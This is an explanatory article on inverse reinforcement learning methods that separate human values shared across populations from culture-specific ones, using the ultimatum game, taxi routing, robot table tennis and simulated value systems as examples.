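# Separating shared human preferences from culture-specific ones in inverse reinforcement learning

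## What does it mean to split inferred values into a shared part and a cultural part?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer people's values from their behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes a record of what people did and estimates a reward function, which assigns each situation and action a number for how much the person supposedly values it. IRL is typically used to train robots from human demonstrations and to model how drivers choose their routes. A smaller body of research fits reward functions to several populations, where a population is any group a researcher pools under one label, such as a country or an ethnic group. Some of these methods split the result into a shared component, which is the same for all the populations, and a cultural component, which may differ between them.

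### One game in two places

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer.

In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, the anthropologist Henrich (2000) ran the game with 21 pairs of Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, and with 15 pairs of anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. He gave both groups the same instructions and set the stake at about 2.3 days' pay in each place (20 soles and $160). All players knew that their anonymous partner came from their own community of about 70 adults. The Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average and the students 48 per cent. The most common offer was 15 per cent among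 the Machiguenga and 50 per cent among the students.

The offers alone do not establish that the students cared more about dividing the money equally, because a proposer who wants only money could also make generous offers in Los Angeles and low ones among the Machiguenga. In Los Angeles, offering $40 instead of $80 raises what the proposer keeps from $80 to $120, which earns more on average only if the chance of acceptance is above two in three. Machiguenga responders accepted nine of the ten offers below 20 per cent, so a proposer who offered 3 of the 20 soles would earn about 15 on average, against 10 for an even split.

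Henrich's interviews suggest that both motives mattered. Some students said they had thought of offering less but wanted to be sure of their $80; others said they offered half "to be fair". The few Machiguenga who offered half also called it fair, and were certain their neighbours would have accepted less. These few had all had unusually close contact with Westerners, especially missionaries.

Responders' refusals look like better evidence, since anyone who turns down money must have some other concern, but there was only one refusal in the two groups. The Machiguenga refused one of 21 offers, and the students refused none because no offer below 20 per cent reached them. The groups' recorded choices therefore barely differ, although their stated attitudes do. Students said they would reject "unfair" offers, usually meaning those below 25 per cent, while several Machiguenga said they would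 take any amount and seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have no record of students facing low offers, the one situation in which the difference would show. Such records do exist for other places. In data from Jerusalem that Henrich tabulates, responders turned down five of seven offers below 20 per cent.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

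IRL describes a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the economics and machine-learning literatures, set out its parts. The state $s$ is everything about the present situation that bears on the choice. The action $a$ is what the person does. The transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ after that action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number that stands for value. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the model assumes that people follow, at least roughly, the policy with the highest expected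 total

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For Henrich's proposer, the state is 20 soles and a partner who has not yet answered, the action is the offer, and the transition is the partner's yes or no. So other people's behaviour enters the model through $p$, and only the proposer's own concerns enter through $r$.

### From behaviour to a reward

Reinforcement learning computes a policy from a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The purpose is to predict behaviour in situations the data do not cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that only copies the expert's turns has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited, but one that learns that the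 expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen.

Most methods keep the search manageable by building the reward from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as the speed limit of a road or the money a partner receives. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, and adding up the features along it gives its feature counts $f_\tau$. Without discounting, the total reward of the trajectory is $w^\top f_\tau$.

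This still leaves too many answers, because many different patterns of behaviour have the same average feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by a principle from statistics: of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed averages, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random one and so adds no preference that the data do not call for. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

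$$P(\tau\mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w^\top f_\tau}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w^\top f_{\tau'}}.$$

Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with total reward. To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-likelihood of the $m$ recorded trajectories,

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(\tau_i\mid w)= w^\top\tilde f-\log Z(w),$$

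where $\tilde f$ is the average observed feature count. The slope of $\log Z(w)$ works out to be the feature count that the model itself expects, which leaves a very simple gradient:

$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid w)\,f_\tau .$$

The gradient is each feature's observed frequency minus its expected frequency. A feature's weight rises if people encounter it more often than the model predicts and falls if they encounter it less often. The search stops when the two frequencies match. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the same likelihood and gradient.

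Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single reward function to data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, using 22 features for types of road and turn. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The learned reward describes the drivers as a group and may not match the preferences of any one of them, just as a reward fitted to a culture may not match those of any one member.

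A toy version of Henrich's game shows how the gradient works and how it can mislead. Suppose that proposers may offer only 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and that the model has one feature, the fraction offered. With a weight of zero, all three offers are equally likely and the expected average is 0.30. The students' average of 0.48 gives a gradient of +0.18, so the weight rises until the expected average is also 0.48. The final weight is about 11.9, which makes each offer about eleven times as likely as the next lower one. The Machiguenga average of 0.26 gives a gradient of −0.04 and a final weight of about −1.5. The toy model has no responder, so it counts the students' fear of rejection as part of the reward. Anyone who read the weights as values could therefore be misled into reporting that people in Los Angeles prize giving and that the Machiguenga mildly dislike it.

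A better model has the responder's answer in the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by multiplying each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. In the ultimatum game the chance of refusal may be the main thing on a proposer's mind. The form that Rawat and Rust describe suits the case better, because it applies the exponential rule at each decision:

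$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the transition probabilities $p$. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets how randomly people choose among options of different value. They almost always take the best option when $\sigma$ is near zero and choose almost at random when it is large. If $p$ includes realistic chances of refusal, the algorithm can at least allow for the possibility that two groups of proposers want the same thing.

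### Skill, convention and goals

*A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Nouri, Georgila and Traum, fits rewards to ultimatum-game data from four countries. It lists three possible explanations for why cultures behave differently, each involving a different part of the decision process.

Two cultures may want the same things, but one may be better at getting them. They then share a reward and differ in how far their policies fall short of the best one, whether from noise or poor planning. Nouri and colleagues doubt this explanation for very simple games. Henrich's fieldwork is a reason to be a little more cautious about ruling it out, because he had to exclude several people who could not answer practice questions after half an hour or more of explanation. Everyone he kept had answered at least two correctly, which should rule out the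 most serious misunderstandings.

Alternatively, people may have the same goals but face different conventions. Drivers in Japan and England keep left and drivers in America keep right, but they all want to arrive quickly and safely, and the safe side depends on where everyone else is driving. The reward is the same, but the transition probabilities differ. Classical game theory has a single notion of utility, so it puts nearly every cultural difference in this category.

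Or the goals themselves differ. People in one place may give more weight to equality, or to a partner's gain, and would keep doing so if they moved somewhere with different habits. Only this kind of difference belongs in a cultural component, because only it is a difference in reward.

Henrich concluded that his subjects may have arrived with different "rules of behavior, expectations of fairness, and/or tastes for punishment", and real cases can mix all three. Expectations about what others will do belong in the transition probabilities, and a taste for punishment belongs in the reward. A rule of behaviour could go in either. A person may follow a rule because breaking it has consequences or because they have come to value following it for its own sake, and the two can look identical to an observer.

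Suppose that some of the difference really is in goals. There are two common ways to write it down. In an additive split, population $k$ has the reward

$$R_k(s,a)=R_{\text{shared}}(s,a)+D_k(s,a),$$

with a common reward and a local departure from it. In a weighted split, every population has the same list of values and its own weights for them:

$$R_k(s,a)=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

On the weighted reading, both of Henrich's groups might like money and dislike inequality, with the students disliking inequality more. The shared part is then the list of things both groups care about, and the cultural part is how much weight each group gives them.

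Both forms assume that a table of numbers can represent what people value, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes this assumption. A reward function can record that someone values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she values being free of flu. This is a problem for any split between shared and cultural values. Two populations might care equally about health but disagree about what protects it, and a reward function with a feature for vaccination would represent that disagreement as a difference in values.

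### Why anyone wants the split

One reason for the split comes from *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a single moral code for AI is hard to construct because cultures differ in their values, norms and practices. It argues that an AI system should instead learn the values of the community it works in by watching people, much as a child does. The demonstration used a cooking game with two groups of Americans. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, said in a University of Washington announcement that developers should not hard-code a universal set of values, and that a company could tune its model to a culture before deploying it there.

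This argument does not require a shared component, since a separate reward for each culture would be enough. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns local behaviour will also learn local prejudice. They suggest filtering what the system learns and does, based on the law or on the society's own principles. A shared component alone could not replace these filters, because it would include any prejudice common to every population.

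Learning from what people do in particular situations may also work better than learning from general statements of their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) introduces *Re3Culture*, a dataset covering China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore that links people's abstract values to the priorities they set in concrete contexts. The paper finds that the abstract profiles only weakly recover those priorities, and that priorities can reverse from one topic to another. Questionnaires about general values are therefore a poor guide to what people prioritize in a particular context. The reversals are also a problem for IRL, because a reward learned in one setting may be wrong in another.

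The reason that does require a shared component is to save data. If most of what drivers want is the same everywhere, a developer entering a new country should not have to learn it all again. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea by combining a driving archetype with a set of weights for the local driving culture, so that adapting to a new place means adjusting the weights. Oliveira and colleagues list as an open question how much local data such an adjustment takes in general. The answer matters because a shared component that saved no data would have little practical use.

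### Identifiability and transfer

A reward is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Rewards usually aren't identifiable. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In the noisier model, a zero reward would predict random choice, but the reward is still not unique. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a reward has $|S|\,|A|$ unknown numbers, while a policy provides only $|S|(|A|-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even a perfectly known policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, and collecting more of the same behaviour doesn't help. Researchers have to add assumptions, for instance that the reward depends on only a few features, and a wrong assumption can fit the behaviour just as well as a right one.

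A reward function inferred from English drivers could reward driving on the left, or it could reward avoiding collisions, which also means keeping left when everyone else does. Both predict the same driving in England, so no amount of English traffic data can distinguish them. On an American road, the first predicts a head-on crash, while the second predicts that the driver will move to the right.

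A transfer test uses a reward learned in one population or task to predict behaviour in another. Changing the task while keeping the people the same checks whether the algorithm has found something they value or only a habit suited to the old task. Changing the population checks whether a cultural component is needed. If a reward learned from Americans, combined with Japanese conventions, predicts Japanese behaviour as well as a reward learned from the Japanese themselves, there is no reason to assume that the two groups have different values. Failure is harder to interpret, because the values may differ, the researcher may have got the conventions wrong, or the original reward may have been one of the many that fitted the American data without being what Americans want.

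## How do algorithms divide a reward between what is shared and what differs?

The simplest approach is to fit a reward function to each population separately and compare the results, as in the toy ultimatum game. A researcher who wants a shared component must then construct it afterwards, for instance by averaging the two rewards and treating each population's difference from the average as cultural. Other methods include a shared component in the fitting itself. Depending on the method, that component is a reward, a list of values, or a probability distribution from which each population's reward is drawn.

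### Separate fits

Observed behaviour does not fully determine a reward function, because one number per state can take any value without changing the behaviour. Separate fits may produce different values for these numbers, so part of the difference between two fitted rewards can come from the fitting itself. Imposing the same convention on every population, such as a fixed average reward in each state, removes this part of the difference. But the convention is then an assumption about people that may be false.

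The other problem is that people's decisions give evidence only about the situations they have been in. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated 128 agents with different rewards in the same environment and recorded 500 decisions from each. They then compared each agent's learned reward with its true one in states that only other agents had visited. Fitting each agent separately gave correlations of 0.74 in a driving simulation, 0.39 in a navigation task and 0.18 in a simulated recommender system, where 1 would mean that the learned reward rises and falls exactly in step with the true one. A method that used all the agents' data but still gave each agent its own reward reached 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78.

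Henrich's students are a human example of the same gap, because they never received a low offer. A pooled method would infer how they would have responded to one from what responders elsewhere did, which helps only if the students resemble those responders.

Merging everyone's data and fitting a single reward covers more states but discards the differences between people. Tran and colleagues found that this approach did badly in all three simulations.

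### A shared reward plus a specific one

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, introduced Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), which is an additive split. It was designed for robots that learn from several people who do the same task in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others stay back and counter-punch. For strategy $i$ the reward is

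$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\alpha_i\,\tilde R_i(s,a).$$

All strategies share the task reward $R_0$. The reward $\tilde R_i$ is specific to strategy $i$, and the researcher chooses its relative weight $\alpha_i$. Both $R_0$ and $\tilde R_i$ are neural networks, so the researcher doesn't have to list the relevant features in advance.

MSRD is an extension of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a reward function and an imitator improve by competing. Training goes round the following loop, one strategy at a time:

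1. The current imitator for strategy $i$, a policy $\pi_i$, acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The algorithm draws an equal number of recorded trajectories from demonstrators who used strategy $i$.
3. A discriminator estimates the probability that each state and action came from a demonstrator and not from the imitator:
$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{e^{R_i(s,a)}}{e^{R_i(s,a)}+\pi_i(a\mid s)}.$$
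The algorithm adjusts $R_0$ and $\tilde R_i$ to make these estimates more accurate. This raises the reward for what demonstrators do and lowers it for what the imitator does.
4. Reinforcement learning changes $\pi_i$ so that it earns more of the new reward, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

The loop converges when the discriminator does no better than chance at telling the imitator from the demonstrators. Then $D_i=\tfrac12$, and the formula gives $R_i(s,a)=\log \pi_i(a\mid s)$. If demonstrators take one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the rewards are about −0.22 and −1.61. The reward now only restates the policy, so anything that shapes the policy, including a local convention, can end up in the reward.

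So far nothing determines the split, because the discriminator depends only on the sum. One could add any amount to $R_0$, subtract the same amount from every $\alpha_i\tilde R_i$, and get identical behaviour. MSRD therefore includes a penalty on the specific part. Over $N$ strategies, the reward networks maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb E_{\text{demo}}\log D_i+\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\log(1-D_i)-\alpha_i\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde R_i(s,a)\rVert_2\Big].$$

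Suppose an action is worth 10 to one group and 6 to another, both groups take it equally often, and $\alpha_i=1$. If $R_0$ is 0, the specific parts are 10 and 6 and the penalty is 16. If $R_0$ is 8, the specific parts are +2 and −2 and the penalty is 4. Whatever the groups have in common therefore tends to move into $R_0$, which is not penalized. But an $R_0$ of 6 or 10 would also give a penalty of 4, so a small penalty does not guarantee that the algorithm has found the right shared part.

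In the loss that Chen and colleagues print, $\alpha_i$ doesn't change which split is best, although they present it as a way to control how much the specific part matters. It multiplies $\tilde R_i$ in the reward and the size of $\tilde R_i$ in the penalty, so doubling $\alpha_i$ and halving $\tilde R_i$ leaves both terms unchanged. The choice of $\alpha_i$ may still affect how training proceeds.

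The design also assumes that demonstrators put completing the task ahead of following their style, so all of them do the task nearly as well as possible. For cultures, this would mean that shared values outweigh culture-specific ones. That may be true of driving, where everyone wants to arrive safely, but it is much less obvious for dividing money with a stranger.

### How well the additive split recovers a known reward

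Checking whether the split is correct requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for people. Chen and colleagues therefore used simulated demonstrators in two standard control tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole, and the true reward rises as the pole gets closer to upright. In the other, a one-legged robot called the hopper earns reward for its forward speed.

They trained the demonstrators by reinforcement learning, using the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. This produced 20 ways of balancing the pole, including leaning it to one side and swinging the cart back and forth, and two ways for the hopper to move, hopping and crawling. They then scored a separate set of good and bad trajectories with the learned task reward and compared the scores with the true ones. MSRD's correlation was 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper. AIRL, which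 fitted one reward to all the demonstrations, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.89 because its reward mixed features of particular strategies with the common goal.

MSRD recovered the specific rewards less accurately than the shared one. Across the 20 pendulum strategies, their average correlation with the true bonus was 0.779, compared with 0.635 when AIRL fitted each strategy separately. The difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043) but would not be in a two-tailed test at the usual 5 per cent level. In the hopper task, MSRD reached 0.85 and 0.93, against 0.80 and 0.82 for AIRL. When Chen and colleagues scored every strategy's trajectories with every specific reward, the right strategy scored highest under 16 of the 20 rewards. For studying cultural differences, these figures matter more than the 0.998, because those differences would appear in the specific rewards.

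**These tests show that the algorithm works on demonstrators who fit its formula.** Chen and colleagues built in a shared component by making each demonstrator from the same task reward plus a bonus, and MSRD then fitted a task reward plus an extra term. They also gave MSRD the correct strategy label for every demonstration.

The "strategies" are also a limited model of cultures. All 20 pendulum controllers had the same cart, physics and goal, and differed only in a bonus for being distinguishable. The simulations include no differences in skill or convention, so we can't tell from them how the algorithm would handle such differences.

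In Chen and colleagues' one test with people, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to teach it three table-tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin). After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. It did best with topspin, returning 90 per cent successfully. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for the students' successful returns and 1.284 for copies that the researchers had altered so that the ball was missed. These results are encouraging for robotics, but the rewards specific to each stroke describe the experimenters' instructions rather than the students' own preferences. The experimenters told the students which stroke to use and kept only successful recordings that closely resembled it.

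### Finding the groups without labels

Country labels are easy to get, but they may not match the groups that actually differ in their values, which could be city and countryside, or old and young. Two successors to MSRD try to find the groups from behaviour. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) presents Dynamic Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (DMSRD). *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) presents FLAIR, which works in nearly the same way.

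Both algorithms take demonstrations one at a time. When a new one arrives, the algorithm first tries to reproduce it by blending the policies it already has. It generates random sets of weights, runs each blend, and keeps the one whose visited states are closest to the demonstration's. It measures closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the best blend's divergence is below a threshold, the algorithm stores the weights and moves on. Otherwise it trains a new policy on the demonstration with AIRL and keeps either that policy or the blend, whichever is closer to the demonstration. It then updates the shared and specific rewards with the MSRD loss.

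An additional loss keeps the specific rewards distinct. Suppose that demonstration $\tau_i$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ on strategy $j$, and that $\tau_{m_j}$ is the "pure" demonstration from which strategy $j$ was first learned. Since probability rises exponentially with total reward, the loss pushes strategy $j$'s specific reward towards

$$e^{\tilde R_j(\tau_i)}=w_{ij}\,e^{\tilde R_j(\tau_{m_j})},$$

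where $\tilde R_j(\tau)$ is the total over the trajectory. A demonstration that is half strategy $j$ should earn about 0.69 less of that reward than the pure one, because $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$. A demonstration with no trace of strategy $j$ should earn as little as possible.

The algorithms blend by averaging actions. This makes sense for table-tennis strokes, because a push is roughly halfway between topspin and slice. It makes much less sense for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, because averaging left and right would put the car in the middle.

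With ten simulated strategies, DMSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.953 with the true one in the pendulum task. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the correlation was 0.614, against 0.586 for MSRD and 0.502 for AIRL. FLAIR reports the same two results for DMSRD and adds 0.582 for a two-legged walking robot. The near-perfect recovery in the original paper is therefore partly due to the pendulum task being very easy. In harder tasks, the best of these algorithms recovers the shared reward only moderately well, even though the demonstrators still fit its formula. The extra loss does seem to help with the specific rewards. In the pendulum task, DMSRD's specific rewards gave the highest score to the right demonstration every time, while MSRD's did so 57 per cent of the time.

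Neither algorithm counts groups reliably. Jayanthi and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations from five base policies. Five demonstrations were pure and 95 were random blends, and DMSRD received the pure ones first. It found five strategies in one run and nine in another. In a similar test of FLAIR with five prototypes, Chen and colleagues report 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for Lunar Lander and 6 for the walker. The count depends on the threshold and on how well AIRL trains, so if FLAIR found 17 groups among people from five countries, that would not mean they had 17 cultures.

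The order of the demonstrations also matters. Both papers warn that if the first ones are too similar, the shared reward will be biased towards them. For cultures, this means that a system trained first on Americans might treat American habits as shared by all humans and everyone else's as deviations.

FLAIR also includes a test with people. One person taught the robot four table-tennis strokes, and 28 others then demonstrated whichever stroke they preferred. When the robot used the best blend of the four, they rated it 66.9 for the task and 96.6 for matching their preference. They gave 56.6 and 90.0 to a policy trained from scratch on their own demonstration. A few prototypes were therefore enough to imitate many strangers at table tennis. But the ratings only measure how the robot played, so they don't show whether the algorithm divided the reward correctly.

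### Shared values with different weights

The additive split does not constrain the culture-specific part of the reward. A weighted split is stricter because only the weights can vary between cultures. The driving method that combines an archetype with weights for the local culture uses a weighted split.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, have the most developed version. They start from a list of $m$ named values, such as safety and comfort, and learn a separate reward for each:

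$$\mathbf R(s,a)=\big(R_{v_1}(s,a),\dots,R_{v_m}(s,a)\big).$$

They call this vector the social grounding. It states how far each action in each situation serves each value, and it is the same for everyone. Agents then fall into clusters, and each cluster $l$ has its own weights $W_l$, which are positive and add up to one. An agent in cluster $l$ has the reward

$$R_l(s,a)=W_l\cdot\mathbf R(s,a).$$

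If an action scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for comfort, a cluster with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives it a score of 0.76, and a cluster with the weights reversed gives it 0.34. Both clusters agree on how safe the action is. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, an earlier paper on the same idea, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) defend the common grounding as a way of recognising that morality is "universal, yet culturally variable".

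The algorithm doesn't learn from recorded behaviour in the usual sense. It learns from comparisons. Each agent sees pairs of trajectories and states which of the two it prefers overall, and also which of the two better serves each value. The probability that an agent with reward $R$ prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$p(\tau,\tau'\mid R)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}},$$

the same exponential rule as before, with only two trajectories to choose from. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

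1. Holding the rewards and weights fixed, it assigns every agent to the cluster that best predicts that agent's overall preferences.
2. Holding the assignments fixed, it adjusts the value rewards $\mathbf R$ and the cluster weights $W_l$ to predict the answers better.

Regrouping the agents changes which weights are best, and changing the weights changes which grouping is best, so the algorithm repeats both steps. This kind of procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, so the algorithm keeps several candidate solutions in memory and occasionally changes one at random before refining it again. According to the supplementary material, fitting the answers about individual values takes priority. If the learned reward for a value fits its labels worse than it has before, the algorithm puts more emphasis on fitting that value before it tries to fit the overall preferences. A further term pushes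 the clusters apart so that they don't duplicate each other.

After making a first guess, the algorithm trains policies for the clusters and has randomly chosen agents compare new pairs of trajectories from those policies. It does this because rewards fitted to a fixed set of comparisons often led to bad behaviour when policies were trained to maximise them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated societies and scored it on comparisons held out from training. *Coherence* is the share of comparisons in which the learned reward for a value matches the agents' labels for that value. *Representativeness* is the share in which an agent's cluster matches that agent's overall preference. A perfect score on either is 1. Both scores are averaged over agents, and the results are averaged over ten runs.

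| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Coherence | professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 | achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 |

In the firefighter simulation, agents put out a fire and rescue people while balancing professionalism (following best practice) against proximity (here, saving lives whatever the consequences). In the other simulation, a car has to reach its destination without endangering pedestrians or driving over bumps.

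The representativeness scores are high, which shows that the clusters predict preferences well, but clusters can score well without matching the true groups. An earlier version of the algorithm scored 0.915 even though it found only two clusters among the firefighters, who had five sets of weights. In the new version's results, the two most similar clusters disagree on only about 5 per cent of the comparisons, so moving an agent from one to the other would hardly change its score. In the car simulation, the clusters can't be the true groups, because four to six clusters represent 14 sets of weights.

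The new algorithm clearly beat an existing one on coherence, which is the better test of the shared part. The existing algorithm, which gave no special treatment to individual values, scored 0.863 and 0.920 on the firefighters' two values and 0.649 on the car's comfort.

All of this depends on labels for individual values, which recorded behaviour does not contain. Film of a firefighter shows what she did, but not which of two rescues she would call more professional. The labels are also the main constraint on the shared part, since without them the "safety" reward could be some blend of safety and comfort that predicts the same choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a good reason to ask for more than behaviour, because a reward learned from behaviour may identify the best course of action but rank the others wrongly. However, their results therefore provide little evidence about whether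 a weighted split can be learned from behaviour alone.

One finding suggests that behaviour alone often can't reveal whether preferences differ. In some runs, two clusters had different preferences between trajectories but led to exactly the same policy, so an observer who saw only their behaviour could not have told them apart.

These simulated agents also match the assumed form, since each had a set of weights over one true reward vector and all of them understood the values identically. Real populations may not match it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect near-consensus on what values mean within a society and in fields such as medicine, and they cite the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as evidence that the weights differ between countries. But two countries may also disagree about what counts as "safe" or "respectful", and a model with a common grounding can represent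 that disagreement only as a difference in weights or as noise.

The 2025 paper used real data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, but each choice between routes was a single decision with no sequence of states. The travellers hadn't said which route better served each value, so the researchers derived those labels from the routes' features. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do learn from demonstrations, in simulations of firefighting and of a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They note that the values are correlated on the roads, which makes an agent's weights harder to learn, a difficulty that would affect any weighted split. If the fast route is usually also the comfortable one, a driver who takes it could care about either.

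*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) shares even less across users. It first trains a network on all users' trajectories to predict how each action will change the state. It then freezes this network and uses preference labels to fit a separate reward on top of it for each cluster of users. The clusters therefore share a model of how the world works, but no preferences. This reduces the amount of data needed, which helps because each user provides only a few noisy labels, but it does not identify which values people share.

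### Rewards drawn from a common distribution

The additive and weighted splits both require a researcher to decide in advance what is common. Hierarchical Bayesian IRL infers more of this from the data. It treats each population's reward as a random draw from a distribution that describes all the populations. The algorithm estimates the distribution's centre, which serves as the shared component, and its width, which measures how much populations differ.

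Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the model for a series of demonstrators who may have different goals. Written for populations, it has four levels:

$$\psi\sim\eta,\qquad R_m\sim\psi,\qquad c_m\sim\text{Gamma},\qquad \pi_m(a\mid s)\propto e^{\,c_m Q^*_m(s,a)}.$$

The common distribution of rewards, $\psi$, is unknown, so the researcher puts a prior $\eta$ on it, a probability distribution over possible distributions. $R_m$ is the reward of population $m$, and $Q^*_m(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The inverse of the noise scale, $c_m$, can differ between populations, so the model can represent one population as less consistent than another without giving it a different reward.

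The simplest of their algorithms is guesswork on a large scale. It makes $K$ complete guesses, each consisting of a common distribution, a reward for every population and a value of $c_m$ for every population. For each guess it works out the policies and calculates the probability $p_m^{(k)}$ that population $m$ would have behaved as recorded. The weight of guess $k$ and the final estimate of each reward are

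$$q^{(k)}=\frac{\prod_m p_m^{(k)}}{\sum_{j}\prod_m p_m^{(j)}},\qquad \hat R_m=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q^{(k)}R_m^{(k)}.$$

The weight is a product over populations, so a guess must fit the behaviour of all of them at once. Evidence about one population therefore affects the estimate for another.

Suppose, in a simpler model with bell curves, that the average population gives some feature a weight of 6, that populations vary around this with a variance of 4, and that one population's own data suggest a weight of 10 with an error variance of 4. Because the two sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 8. With ten times as much data, the error variance falls to 0.4 and the estimate moves to about 9.6. The estimate for a population with little data thus stays fairly close to the average, and more data move it towards what that population's behaviour suggests. Fitting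 each population separately corresponds to an infinite variance between populations, and fitting a single pooled reward corresponds to a variance of zero.

In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's main model, rewards are never negative and add up to one over all the states. Without this restriction, the algorithm could double every reward, halve $c_m$ and predict the same behaviour. But the restriction also gives every population the same total reward, so the model can't represent one population as caring more about everything than another does.

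They also called the exponential rule "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offered an alternative in which the researcher states how close to optimal the demonstrators probably are. The algorithm infers the demonstrators' policy from the data, calculates how much that policy would lose under each candidate reward, and favours the rewards under which it loses little. In a small task where the demonstrations were long, this method needed far fewer samples than the simple guessing algorithm.

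Their tests used artificial problems. In one, the algorithm had ten demonstrations in total, and its advantage over plain imitation increased as the number of tasks went from one to ten. In another, it had one 50-step demonstration of each of 20 tasks. They drew the tasks' rewards from a hierarchy, so once again the demonstrators had exactly the structure that the model assumes. The hierarchical model had a lower loss than a model that assumed one common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks, because more tasks give a better estimate of the common distribution.

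When the "tasks" are cultures, each population is one task, and there are usually very few of them. Two or four countries are too few to estimate precisely how much human cultures vary, so the estimate would depend heavily on the prior $\eta$. A study of cultures would also need one more level in the model, because individuals vary within a population as well as between populations.

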